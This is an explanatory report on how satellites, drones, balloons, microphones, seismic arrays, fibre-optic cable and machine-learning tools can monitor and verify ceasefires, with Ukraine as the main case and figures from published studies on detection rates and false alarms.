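# Autonomous systems for monitoring, verifying and enforcing ceasefires without lethal force

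## What does a ceasefire monitor do, and which parts can machines do?

A ceasefire is an agreement to stop fighting, and it often also specifies where each side may keep its troops and weapons. Ceasefire monitors check whether the parties comply. They patrol, staff observation posts, talk to residents and officers, and record what they find. The United Nations has kept military observers between India and Pakistan since 1949, and since the 1970s monitors at some truces have also used sensors. The equipment now includes cameras on masts, microphones, satellites, ground-vibration sensors, and drones (uncrewed aircraft of any size).

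*Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that an estimated 70 per cent of ceasefires have no monitoring and verification arrangement. Grand-Clément also reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements from 2000 to 2021 to see what monitors have to check. Besides shooting, this includes troop movements, stored weapons, recruitment, prisoner releases, aid deliveries and hate speech. Machines do best with the large and visible items. A satellite image may show a tank leaving a depot, but it will not show a forced recruitment inside a house.

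### Who lets the monitors in

Unarmed monitors cannot force access, so they need the parties to consent to their presence and usually to their routes and equipment too. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) paper on a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, treats consent as vital for intrusive equipment such as long-range drones, because a party that has not agreed to them will see them as spying. Kemp also sees room for a bargain, in which a party that refuses advanced technology should accept more human monitors and a party that wants few foreigners on its soil should accept more machines.

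A written mandate sets which area the monitors cover, what they may inspect, whether they may name a culprit and who reads their reports. Drones now need their own terms, and *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), which UNIDIR published in November 2026, sets out options for mediators.

The opposing forces face each other along a line of contact. Many agreements create a buffer zone between the forces and bar troops or certain weapons from it. For Ukraine, Kemp assumes a line of more than 1,000 kilometres and a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide, which is far more ground than any likely number of monitors could patrol.

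Two kinds of institution handle what the monitors find. A joint commission brings together officers from the opposing sides to deal with incidents. A third party is a state or organisation outside the conflict that monitors or guarantees the agreement. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), the handbook of the UN's political department (DPPA), says a third party must also be acceptable to both sides. An agreement can use both. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a military commission and a separate commission of neutral nations, an arrangement that GCSP's *Third-party Support for Ceasefire Mediation in Ukraine* presents as one model. In Myanmar in 2015, the army, the ethnic armed groups and civil society monitored the ceasefire through a mechanism that included no international third party. For Ukraine, GCSP's *Drawing a line* (2025) combines a joint commission, a third-party liaison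 team to help it, a buffer zone, and an international mission to monitor the ceasefire and verify that heavy weapons have been withdrawn.

### One mortar round

A single incident shows what a ceasefire monitor does. Shortly after ten at night, a crew fires one round from a 120-millimetre mortar, a tube that launches explosive shells in a high arc. The round crosses the line of contact and lands in a garden, injuring nobody. The ceasefire forbids all firing and bars mortars of this size from a strip on either side of the line.

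Someone or something has to notice when weapons are fired, and a monitor close by can do it by ear. One August night, a patrol from the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM), which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran from 2014 to 2022, was in its base at Schastia, north of Luhansk. The patrol heard four mortar rounds being fired somewhere to the south and within seconds felt four impacts, 200 metres away or less. UNIAN's *OSCE SMM evacuates forward patrol base in Schastia due to shelling* quotes this account from the mission's own spot report. People near enough to hear well are also near enough to be hit, and the shelling led the mission to evacuate the base.

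A machine can watch all night, and many violations happen after dark, as Kemp notes. The OSCE's *Daily Report* of 27 October 2021 lists 40 explosions, 82 projectiles and one muzzle flash recorded in a single night by one camera near Bohdanivka, south-west of Donetsk. Ground vibrations carry further than any camera can see. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) describes how the Norwegian research institute NORSAR automatically detected and located 1,282 explosions in north-western Ukraine between February and November 2022. People then screened the results for false alarms. The existing stations there generally miss light mortars, so a night with no recorded explosions may still have had some.

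The monitor must then work out where the round landed and where it was fired from. The patrol at Schastia knew the impacts were close, but could place the mortar only at "an undetermined distance" to the south. The Bohdanivka camera gave directions and a rough range of 2 to 5 kilometres. Several microphones together can locate a mortar more precisely. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up the bang three seconds before another, the mortar was about a kilometre nearer to the first. That difference places the mortar somewhere on a curve between the two. A third microphone gives another curve, and the mortar was where the curves cross. According to NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), Ukrainian systems combine this method with artificial intelligence to locate artillery up to 25 kilometres away.

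The next step is to identify the weapon. Its calibre matters in this incident because the agreement treats a 120-millimetre mortar differently from a rifle. A human monitor goes to the garden in daylight, measures the crater, looks at the pattern of shrapnel marks and talks to the owners. Sometimes this establishes both the weapon and the direction of fire. CivilM+'s *Five residential houses were damaged by mortar fire in Verkhnoshyrokivske* reproduces an SMM report in which monitors determined from a crater in soft ground that a 120-millimetre mortar round had come from the north-west. In other cases the evidence is less complete. In the OSCE's *Daily Report* (2021) of 24 September, monitors had craters, holed windows and the accounts of two residents who had heard the shelling. They concluded that the rounds were probably 120-millimetre, but they could not assess the direction of fire.

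Machines can help identify weapons fire from sound or images. *Acoustic detection tech enables UK army to identify artillery, mortar fire faster* (Electronics360, 2026) describes a British system that uses the muzzle blast, the crack of a supersonic projectile, and the impact. Mortar rounds generally fly slower than sound, so the absence of a crack suggests a mortar. Cameras are less informative for this task. Of the 40 explosions at Bohdanivka, the mission classed 27 as airbursts and left 13 undetermined.

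Suppose the crater and the microphones both indicate that the round came from a field four kilometres to the north-west. Attribution, meaning establishing which party was responsible, also requires knowing whose troops held the field that night. They may have fired on orders, a local commander may have settled a private score, or another group may have staged the attack to discredit them. Dando and colleagues want far more sensors at ceasefires, but accept that remote sensing (observation by instruments with no operator beside them) cannot settle attribution on its own in every case. Human investigators can question the unit's officers and compare their account with the record, provided that both sides let them through and guarantee their safety. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) lists an inability to attribute responsibility among the SMM's problems.

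Software can do only part of the reporting. It can record the time of each explosion, map it and send out a report within minutes, but people have to decide beforehand who receives the reports, how often, and whether the public may read them. Kemp notes that when published reports listed violations without naming the side responsible, each party used the entries that suited it to blame the other. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher warn that missions with this technology may be tempted to track every shot, which reveals little about what the shots meant. A person still has to judge which incidents are serious enough for a telephone call that night, such as a mortar round landing in a garden, and which are not, such as a burst of rifle fire over an empty field.

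Monitors may respond to mortar fire simply by calling a liaison officer on each side and asking both to hold their fire. Or they may send up a drone to look for the mortar, or a patrol at first light with a representative of each army on board. UN DPPA advises settling disputes at the lowest level that can manage it, and passing upwards only what the people on the spot cannot resolve. Machines alone cannot do this, because although a drone can find the mortar quickly, a person has to persuade its crew to stop. When President Zelensky suggested in early 2025 that American satellites and drones could monitor a ceasefire, Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* (2025) objected that the plan seemed to lack any means of investigating alleged breaches or managing incidents in the field, and that experience in eastern Ukraine pointed to a need for daily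 follow-up.

### Four words that people run together

Monitoring is observing and recording what happens under an agreement. Verification is judging whether a party has kept a specific term of it. Attribution is naming the party responsible for a violation, and enforcement is acting to stop or penalize one. Usage varies, and UN DPPA warns that no set definitions exist and that the parties should agree on their own. It treats the investigation that leads to attribution as part of verification.

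The round in the garden shows why these words need to be kept distinct. If the camera recorded a flash and a bang but nobody could reach the village, the event has been monitored but not verified. The bang could have had an innocent cause, such as the quarry blasts that NORSAR had to take into account. If monitors reach the crater and find mortar fragments, they can verify that someone broke the ban on firing, even if the direction of fire is unclear and they cannot attribute it to anyone. They cannot tell from the crater alone whether someone also broke the separate ban on mortars near the line, because that depends on where the mortar stood.

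A mission may also know exactly who fired and have no power to act. Kemp thinks monitors in Ukraine would be unlikely to have an enforcement mandate, and warns that without some way of holding violators to account, technology only gets violations reported sooner. Even if the mission can't punish violators, each side can discipline its own troops through a joint commission, or the organisation behind the mission can apply political pressure.

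Enforcement can also come before all the other steps. An army under fire may have its own microphones and shell the suspected field within minutes, before any monitor has looked at a crater. Armies buy acoustic sensors for this purpose. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches production of acoustic sensors for artillery detection* (2025) reported that the military uses the Ukrainian systems to find and destroy Russian artillery positions, mostly mortars. Gunners and monitors detect, locate and identify a mortar in much the same way, which partly explains why armies distrust monitoring equipment that they do not control.

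### How much the machine does by itself

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as navigating, detecting or intercepting, without a person directing each step. The term covers a wide range of systems, but much of what people call autonomous at ceasefires doesn't meet this definition.

At the lowest level of autonomy, a person flies the drone. The OSCE's *Daily Report* (2021) of 26 October describes an SMM patrol that heard gunfire it believed was aimed at its small drone, landed the drone and left the area. The mission's larger, long-range drones were no more autonomous. Global Observatory (2021) reports that the company that supplied them also operated them under contract, and that staff at headquarters analysed the imagery.

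A drone that steers itself needs less attention from its operator, who marks points on a map for it to fly between. People still decide where it goes and interpret its pictures.

Software can do some of the monitoring by flagging events for a person to identify. Grand-Clément's *What role can technology play in enabling remote ceasefire monitoring and verification?* gives the example of UN peacekeepers in Cyprus, who have used cameras with motion sensors to watch the buffer zone. NORSAR's catalogue of explosions is another example.

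A system that acts on its own finding goes a step further. In Kemp's proposals for Ukraine, listening posts along the edge of a buffer zone would detect and flag an unknown drone's radio signals. The monitors, if they had the authority, would then jam its control link with radio noise. If the software could start the jamming without waiting for the monitors, it would be acting on its own finding.

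Most systems used at ceasefires so far are drones flown by a pilot, drones following a set route, or software that flags events for a person to check. Grand-Clément found that missions had used technology mainly to collect data and only to a limited extent to analyse it, and judged machines less suited to verification than to monitoring.

### Force against machines, force against people

When machines act, nonlethal force becomes relevant. This is force intended to stop or deter people without killing them, though it can still cause injury or death. Ceasefire specialists sometimes use "nonlethal" differently. For example, Grand-Clément's list of monitored activities has a heading for "non-lethal hostile activity", which covers reconnaissance and intrusions into a buffer zone.

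Using force against objects is very different from using it against people. Jamming a drone, catching it in a net or ramming it with another drone usually affects only the drone, though it can fall on people and may carry explosives. A painful noise or dazzling light directed at soldiers who walk into a buffer zone acts directly on their bodies, and a machine that chooses when to use such force raises legal and moral questions that a net across a road does not. Kemp's measures against intruding drones, which range from jamming to interceptors and nets strung between tethered balloons, are all directed at objects.

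All of these systems carry three risks. The first is escalation: a false alarm, a hasty finding or the machine's own action could restart the fighting. The second is deception: one side could blind the sensors, feed them false signals or stage an attack that gets blamed on the other. The third is control by one side: whoever owns the sensors and the data could hide its own violations, publish only its enemy's, or use the information to pick targets.

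## What can each kind of sensor detect?

Ceasefire monitors use sensors that record light, heat, radio echoes, sound or vibration, and what a sensor records largely determines what it misses. A camera needs a clear view of its target, and a microphone has to be fairly close to a gun to record it firing. A seismometer can be 100 kilometres away, but it registers only the heavier explosions. A mortar round landing in a garden at night is hard for nearly all of these sensors to detect, because the event is small, brief and in the dark.

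### Satellites

An optical satellite photographs the ground in reflected sunlight. Grand-Clément considers a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres per pixel sufficient for ceasefire monitoring. At 50 centimetres, a tank seven metres long spans 14 pixels, enough to count the tanks in a depot. The barrel of a 120-millimetre mortar is under two metres long and spans at most four pixels, and a soldier photographed from above fills one or two.

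Optical satellites are good at finding convoys, trenches and new construction. In 2011 the Satellite Sentinel Project found new roads in Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan. Local witnesses confirmed the roads, and the finding helped to warn that armed forces were about to deploy there. Outsiders can check a commercial image, which makes it easier to trust. Optical satellites cannot photograph the ground through cloud or trees, or in darkness, and sharper images cost more.

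A radar satellite sends down radio pulses and combines the echoes from many points along its orbit into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. The best commercial radar images now have a resolution of around 25 centimetres, and night and cloud have little effect on them. But the images are grainy, and it takes a trained analyst to tell one vehicle from another. Most commercial radars do not penetrate leaves. The 2025 policy brief by Dando and colleagues describes radar imaging as slow and costly compared with ordinary satellite photography.

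Heat-detecting satellites measure infrared radiation. Fire services use them to find wildfires, and during a ceasefire they can find burning ammunition depots or fields set alight by shelling. Each pixel from NASA's VIIRS instrument is about 375 metres across, so the instrument can detect a large fire but not an individual gun. It also can't distinguish a fire started by a shell from one lit by a farmer.

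Some satellites measure artificial light at night, which can reveal a power cut. The NASA remote-sensing specialist Ranjay Shrestha warned in Popular Science's *Seismic sensors reveal the true intensity of explosions in Ukraine* that analysts might mistake a deliberate blackout for damage, because Ukrainians were turning off their lights to avoid air attacks.

### The gaps between satellite passes

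Suppose a column of howitzers leaves its store, drives around for three hours and returns. One satellite passes over each day, at a random time. The chance that the satellite passes during those three hours is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. If *n* passes are evenly spaced through the day, the chance of catching a movement that lasts *L* hours is *nL*/24, up to a maximum of 1. Four passes a day would catch the howitzers half the time, and eight would always catch them, because the passes would be three hours apart.

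Eight passes are certain to catch the column only if they are evenly spaced. If they came at independent random times, each would miss the column with probability 21/24, and all eight would miss it with probability (21/24)⁸, or about 34 per cent. If cloud hides half of all passes, a single optical satellite's chance of seeing the column falls from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent, and the chance for eight evenly spaced ones falls from certainty to 50 per cent. Some of the eight passes come at night, when only radar satellites can produce a usable image.

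These figures hold only if the column's commander doesn't know when the satellites pass. A satellite keeps to a fixed orbit and, as Grand-Clément notes, photographs a given place at a specific time each day. If there is only one pass a day, a commander who knows its time can move at another hour and reduce the chance of detection to zero. According to the 2025 brief by Dando and colleagues, the parties in eastern Ukraine were suspected of timing their movements for when the satellites that supplied the SMM were not overhead.

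This has become harder. There are now many more satellites, and commercial companies can photograph a chosen place within minutes or hours of a request (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, RAND Corporation).

The problem only arises for events that end before the next pass. If the howitzers leave and stay away, one clear image the next day shows they have gone. This is why Charap and colleagues recommend satellites for Ukraine's border with Belarus, where the main worry is a build-up of troops. Satellite images showed troops building up there before the 2022 invasion.

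### Drones and tethered balloons

Monitors can use a drone to bring a camera close to a target at a time they choose. Many drones also carry an infrared camera, which can show at night that an engine has been running. The International Committee of the Red Cross has used infrared cameras on drones to look for landmines, because a mine can be slightly warmer or cooler than the soil around it.

Drones vary widely in range and endurance. Kemp puts the range of small quadcopters at 5 kilometres, and Grand-Clément puts the flight time of drones with rotors at 20 to 30 minutes. Keeping one above a single crossing for a whole day would take at least 48 half-hour flights, so monitors mostly use quadcopters for brief observation during patrols. Some medium-range drones can fly 150 to 200 kilometres and stay up for six hours. Long-range drones can fly for 20 hours or more and carry 150 to 300 kilograms,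 enough for a radar as well as cameras.

Long-range drones are expensive. The SMM hired a contractor to run them, and Charap and colleagues report that the contract took 17 per cent of the mission's budget in 2016. Bad weather can ground any drone, and trees hide what is beneath them. Soldiers can also shoot a drone down or jam it, and they have reason to, because they can't easily tell a monitor's drone from one about to attack them.

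A tethered balloon, or aerostat, stays over one place for much longer. Its cable supplies power and carries data back. Its main advantage is height. On flat ground, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.57 times the square root of the camera's height in metres. The horizon is therefore about 16 kilometres away for a camera on a 20-metre mast and 113 kilometres away for one on a balloon at 1,000 metres. Haze and lens quality reduce the useful range well below this, but a balloon can still cover ground that a hill or a row of houses would hide from a mast.

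UN peacekeepers in Mali and the Central African Republic have used balloons with cameras and other sensors. Charap and colleagues expect civilians and soldiers to find them less threatening than drones, because a tethered balloon plainly can't attack anyone. Crews have to bring the balloons down in high winds and keep them supplied with helium. A balloon can also break loose and drag its cable. Gunfire can bring one down, although the sensors often survive, and a crew may be able to launch a replacement within a day.

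### Fixed cameras and ground radar

A fixed camera works well where monitors know what they want to watch, such as a crossing point or the gate of a weapons store. Kemp favours cameras that can turn, tilt and zoom, with thermal sensors for use at night. Such a camera is cheap to run, but it records nothing behind a hill or outside its field of view, and fog can make it useless.

A camera can give the direction of a muzzle flash, but not an accurate distance. Adding a microphone beside the camera makes it possible to calculate the distance from the delay between flash and bang. A ten-second delay means the gun is 3.4 kilometres away. Bright lights and lasers can obstruct a camera, but the Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* points out that the obstruction also gives information about what is happening near the camera.

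Ground radar works in darkness, rain and fog. It sends out radio pulses, and the time an echo takes to return gives the distance to an object. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is moving towards or away from the radar. This makes a vehicle or a walking person stand out from the still ground, but the radar can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. It also needs a clear line to its target, so woods and hills block it, and a small drone can fly beneath its coverage.

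Counter-battery radar tracks shells through the air. It measures several points on a shell's path, and software extends the curve back to the gun and forward to the point of impact. It has a longer range than microphones and can track many shells at once. It would probably be the best single sensor for the mortar round in the garden, because a mortar fires in a high arc that soon rises above trees and houses.

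The SMM nevertheless decided against using counter-battery radar. An army can detect the radar's transmissions, mistake it for enemy equipment and fire on it, endangering the crew beside it. Charap and colleagues suggest putting the radars on tethered balloons, which carry no crew and which an army is less likely to mistake for enemy equipment.

### Microphones

Microphones are the best of these sensors at detecting rifle fire. They work at night and without a clear view, but they need a steady power supply and have to be near the shooting, which exposes them to damage and theft. They also pick up other sounds, such as tractors and thunder, so software or an analyst has to identify the gunfire. In towns, sound bounces off buildings and reaches the microphones by several routes, which can put the calculated position of the gunfire in the wrong street.

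The SMM tried microphones but stopped using them in 2020. According to Charap and colleagues, its equipment could locate single shots from rifles and artillery but struggled when many weapons fired at once. The technology seems to have improved since then, judging by the Ukrainian army's newer networks. Microphones also work better during a ceasefire than in a battle, as long as the ceasefire is holding and shots are few.

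### Explosions felt through the ground

An explosion on the ground sends vibrations through the rock as well as sound through the air. The fastest vibration is the P-wave, which squeezes the rock, and the slower S-wave shakes it from side to side. At typical speeds of 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, they reach a seismometer 100 kilometres away after about 17 and 29 seconds. Analysts can calculate the distance from the 12-second gap. The sound arrives almost five minutes after the explosion. Part of it is infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and can travel hundreds of kilometres.

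Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, used these waves to follow a war in close to real time, and describe this as the first known case. Their study produced NORSAR's catalogue of 1,282 explosions. The data came from the Malyn array, a group of 24 seismometers about 100 kilometres north-west of Kyiv. The instruments are around 2 kilometres apart, and the array is 27 kilometres across. It belongs to the worldwide network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, and its designers meant it to detect explosions more than 3,300 kilometres away.

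Waves from distant sources cross the array as nearly straight lines, so analysts can work out their direction from the small delays between seismometers. This doesn't work for shells that land nearby, so the NORSAR team used migration and stacking, which seismologists developed to locate very small earthquakes.

For each seismometer, the software divides the average shaking over 0.3 seconds by the average over 3 seconds. This ratio jumps when a wave arrives. For each point on a map grid with one-kilometre spacing, the software looks up how long P-waves and S-waves would take to reach each seismometer. It shifts each seismometer's record of the ratio back by those travel times and adds the records together. The jumps line up and produce a high total for the point and moment at which a shell landed, but mostly fail to line up for other points. When the total passes a set threshold, the software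 records a possible explosion.

The catalogue covers 24 February to 3 November 2022 and an area of about 300 by 222 kilometres. It lists an average of 29 explosions a day until the end of March. The array recorded the last heavy bombardment on 31 March and only two explosions on 1 April, the day before reports that Russian forces had withdrawn from the Kyiv region. A ceasefire that took hold would probably produce a similar drop in recorded explosions.

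Within 100 kilometres of the array, the automatic locations were accurate to within 5 kilometres and the times to within a second. On 20 May 2022, the system detected three explosions at the town of Malyn almost four hours before the mayor announced a missile attack. The automatic location was 1.4 kilometres from the crater at the railway station. When analysts processed the signals by hand and included the sound waves, their location was within 100 metres of the crater. An error of 5 kilometres matters in a ceasefire because it is a third of the width of the buffer zone that Kemp assumes for Ukraine.

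The team identified sound waves from only 29 per cent of the explosions, by the shaking they caused in the ground beneath the seismometers. Sound from the other explosions may have scattered or faded on the way, or the wind may have carried it upwards.

Dando and colleagues checked the catalogue against Liveuamap, a website that collects media reports of attacks. The two counts rose and fell together. On every day of the war in February and March except 25, 26 and 27 February, the array detected more explosions than the media reported attacks. This comparison somewhat overstates the array's advantage, since one reported attack may involve dozens of shells. Still, it shows that a single array can record much shelling that never reaches the news.

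The software also produced many false alarms. On 7 March, the busiest day, the researchers went through the recordings by hand and found 74 explosions that the array should have located. At the chosen threshold, the software detected 94.6 per cent of them, but 58 per cent of all its detections were false. On 20 May it detected 70 per cent, and more than 90 per cent of its detections were false, largely because of repeated signals that probably came from mining in Belarus.

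The researchers therefore discarded every detection located in Belarus or within the array and checked the rest by eye. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more real explosions. Brissaud, Myklebust and colleagues (2023) tested a machine-learning detector on the same data as an alternative.

Seismic data give only a rough idea of an explosion's size. The study's upper estimate uses the formula *M* = 0.8834 log₁₀ *W* − 1.4221, where *M* is the magnitude and *W* is the weight of explosive in kilograms. The automatic magnitudes were typically within 0.3 of those analysts calculated by hand, but in this formula a difference of 0.3 changes the weight by a factor of more than two. For an air strike on Chernihiv on 10 March, the estimates ran from 352 to 3,083 kilograms. The weakest explosions in the catalogue were probably about as powerful as a 152-millimetre shell,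 which contains 7.65 kilograms of explosive. A 120-millimetre mortar round contains less, so the array might well have missed the one in the garden.

Even with a stronger signal, the array couldn't have identified who fired. A gun's muzzle blast goes mostly into the air, so only the shell's impact is likely to shake the ground enough for distant seismometers to detect. The catalogue therefore almost certainly shows where shells landed rather than where they were fired from, and it includes no rifle fire.

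Goertz-Allmann, Dando and colleagues (2024) then compared the signals from different kinds of attack, including artillery, cruise missiles, air strikes and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023. According to a 2025 brief by Dando and colleagues, seismic data helped to establish that explosives had almost certainly destroyed the dam, although some people had blamed poor maintenance. Similar analysis showed that explosions had caused the leaks in the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022.

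The brief also argues for these sensors on cost, with a high-quality seismometer at about $20,000, an infrasound instrument at about $10,000 and simple instruments from $600. Twenty-four good seismometers would cost about $480,000, before installation and staff. Monitors can put them in basements or bunkers far from the line of contact, where soldiers are less likely to find or damage them. But existing stations cover northern and western Ukraine better than the south and east, where most of the fighting has been, so monitoring a ceasefire there would require new stations.

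Infrasound instruments could fill some of the gaps. Grand-Clément describes prototypes that could detect explosions from conventional weapons 25 to 40 kilometres away. They did not work below −12 °C, and rain and snow could affect them, which is a drawback in a Ukrainian winter.

### Fibre-optic cable

An ordinary fibre-optic cable can also detect vibrations. A device at one end, called an interrogator, sends laser pulses down the glass, and tiny flaws along its length scatter a little of the light back. A footstep or a passing vehicle stretches the fibre slightly and changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where the disturbance is. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so light that returns after a ten-thousandth of a second has travelled 10 kilometres out and 10 back. One interrogator can typically cover tens of kilometres of cable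 and locate a disturbance to within about ten metres.

Distributed acoustic sensing suits places where nothing should be moving. Dando and colleagues suggest laying cable around stores of heavy weapons, so that a tank could not leave without crossing it, and Kemp also proposes it for the line of contact. Unlike a satellite, the cable works continuously, so it would detect the howitzers' three-hour trip whenever it took place.

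The cable misses anything that doesn't shake the ground near it, including most drones. It also registers deer and farm vehicles, and it can't show whose soldiers walked past. Cutting it disables everything beyond the cut, although the interrogator can locate the break. Kemp points out that laying it requires digging a trench, in some places close to the front line, where the ground may be heavily mined. Dando and colleagues still regard the technique as less mature than ordinary seismology.

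### Which sensors catch which violations

Some of these sensors work best in combination. Seismometers can show where a heavy shell landed and microphones where it came from, which is one reason Kemp expects combining them would help with attribution. The table rates each type of sensor for common violations, assuming it is working and within range. "Often" means that the sensor would usually catch the violation, and "sometimes" means that whether it does depends on timing, weather or position. Imaging satellites include optical and radar satellites, and ground radar includes counter-battery radar.

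| Violation | Imaging satellites | Heat satellites | Drones and balloons | Fixed cameras | Ground radar | Microphones | Seismic and infrasound | Fibre-optic cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle fire | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Often | No | Sometimes |
| One mortar round at night | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Heavy shelling | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
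| Howitzers leaving a store for three hours | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Often | Often | No | No | Often |
| Troops massing over several weeks | Often | No | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Soldiers walking into a buffer zone at night | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | No | No | Often |
| Small drone crossing the line | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
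| New trenches | Often | No | Often | Sometimes | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| New mines | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No | Sometimes |

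## How does a signal become a finding that someone broke the truce?

Sensors record a lot of innocent activity, so a monitoring mission has to sort their recordings before it can accuse anyone. Software first picks out sudden changes, such as a bang, a flash or a new hole in a roof. It then matches changes that several sensors recorded at about the same time and place, and classifies the result as, for example, a mortar round, a quarry blast or thunder. After an analyst checks the result, the mission tries to establish who was responsible and decides whether to report the incident. Machine learning helps most with the early steps. It does little to show who ordered a crew to fire, and it can't determine which violations matter.

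### From recordings to events

NORSAR's software detects explosions using a fixed rule that looks for a sudden jump in ground shaking. A machine-learning detector learns from recordings that people have labelled, and it can often find weaker signals. Noise can still interfere with detection. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025) describes gunshot detectors mounted on vehicles, where engine noise hides muzzle blasts, causes false alarms and often leads to errors in locating the shooter. The developers trained a neural network to filter out the noise.

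Software called an associator matches signals from several stations by searching for a place and time that would explain them. It can build an event out of unrelated noises, merge two explosions into one, split one into two, or put a real explosion in the wrong place. Liao and Lee (2026), in *QuakeConsensus*, counted these errors for five associators, using earthquake signals from Taiwan mixed with unrelated ones. For ordinary earthquakes, between 5.3 and 10.2 per cent of the events were false. For the aftershocks of the 2024 Hualien earthquake, which at their peak came about twice a minute, between 11.8 and 46.8 per cent were false. Heavy shelling would crowd signals together in a similar way.

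The network that monitors the nuclear test ban has long experience with this problem. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events in its dataset. One reason is that the software uses only the stations that detected something, while analysts also check those that didn't. If an explosion was strong enough to register 500 kilometres away, a working station at 100 kilometres should normally have recorded it too, so a missing detection there suggests that the event never happened. The paper's classifier scores how well both the detections and the missing detections fit the physics. An analyst can see which part of the evidence fits badly, which would also help a ceasefire mission explain its decision to a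 sceptical general.

Making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that 51 per cent of the events in the test-ban network's automatic bulletin were real, and that the bulletin contained 6.4 per cent of the known events. New software found three times as many known events with the same proportion of false ones. When its developers raised its sensitivity until it found 33 per cent of the known events, only 14 per cent of its detections were real.

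### Mapping war damage with a radar satellite

Software can also detect damage by comparing satellite images of one place over time. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses free images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a shell hole. But an intact building usually returns a fairly steady radar echo, which often changes when the building is ruined. The echo may become stronger or weaker, so software that looks only for weaker echoes would miss some of the damage.

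The training labels came from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, whose analysts had compared sharp commercial images from before and after attacks. Dietrich and colleagues kept the 10,934 locations in 18 areas that the analysts had marked as destroyed or severely damaged. They trained the software on the four areas with the most labels, including Mariupol, and tested it on the other fourteen. They used radar data from the same locations before the 2022 invasion as examples of undamaged buildings.

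For each pixel, the tool compares a reference year, February 2020 to February 2021, with a three-month period the user chooses. The satellite records echoes in two polarisations (orientations of the radar wave). For each polarisation in each period, the tool calculates seven statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation and two measures of the distribution's shape. A random forest of 50 decision trees turns the resulting 28 numbers into a damage score between 0 and 1. The tool averages the scores from different orbits, because a building reflects radar differently from each side.

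A building's score is the average score of the pixels it overlaps, weighted by the overlap. For its two-year map, the team counted a building as damaged if its score reached a threshold in any three-month period after the invasion and had stayed below it throughout the year before.

With a threshold of 0.5, the tool detected 84.6 per cent of the damaged test locations, and 67.1 per cent of its detections were correct. When the threshold was raised to 0.655, 90.3 per cent of its detections were correct, but it found only 46.5 per cent of the damaged locations.

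These figures depend on how common damage is. They imply that about 35 per cent of the test cases were damaged, far more than in most towns. At the higher threshold, the tool wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of undamaged cases. If 30 of 1,000 buildings were damaged, the same rates would produce about 14 correct detections and 26 false ones. Excluding buildings that were already flagged before the invasion should remove some, but not all, of the false detections. The tool estimated that more than 400,000 buildings had been damaged in two years, or 2.7 per cent of those larger than 50 square metres. Far from the front, it found considerably more damage than the World Bank had, apparently because it flagged construction as damage.

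This would be a serious weakness during a ceasefire, when people start to rebuild. Dietrich and colleagues also accept that the tool cannot confirm damage to an individual building. Monitors could still use it to choose which villages to visit, and it could cover the whole line of contact at little cost.

Sentinel-1 can also provide faster results. Jamon Van Den Hoek, a geographer at Oregon State University, has used it with Corey Scher to map damage in Gaza. In a December 2025 interview with Deen Sharp, Van Den Hoek said their fastest update took four hours and that mapping continued after the ceasefire. The method needs a long series of earlier images, and almost none existed for Sudan. Damage maps can also disagree when teams count the same number of damaged buildings. One team may report that 60 per cent of Gaza's buildings are damaged and another 80 per cent, because the first has a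 more complete list of the buildings that stood before the war.

### Newer software for reading images

Labelled images of war damage are scarce, and researchers have tried several ways around this. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that needs no labelled examples of fire damage. It compresses images into short numerical descriptions, and a large change in these suggests a fire. It outperformed older methods, but was tested on only a few cases in Sudan. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine*, Sumyk, Kosovan and Voitsitska (2026) generated artificial images of bombed fields for training and kept real ones for testing. According to *Changes in Gaza* (2025), damage assessment after natural disasters has mostly recorded whether a building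 changed, while conflict areas may require finer distinctions between types of change. Such distinctions would help monitors tell damage from house construction, which does not violate a truce.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers classify whole image tiles, some classify pixels and others classify buildings, often with different damage categories (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*). Software also performs poorly on regions and events unlike those in its training data, so human experts still make most rapid damage maps.

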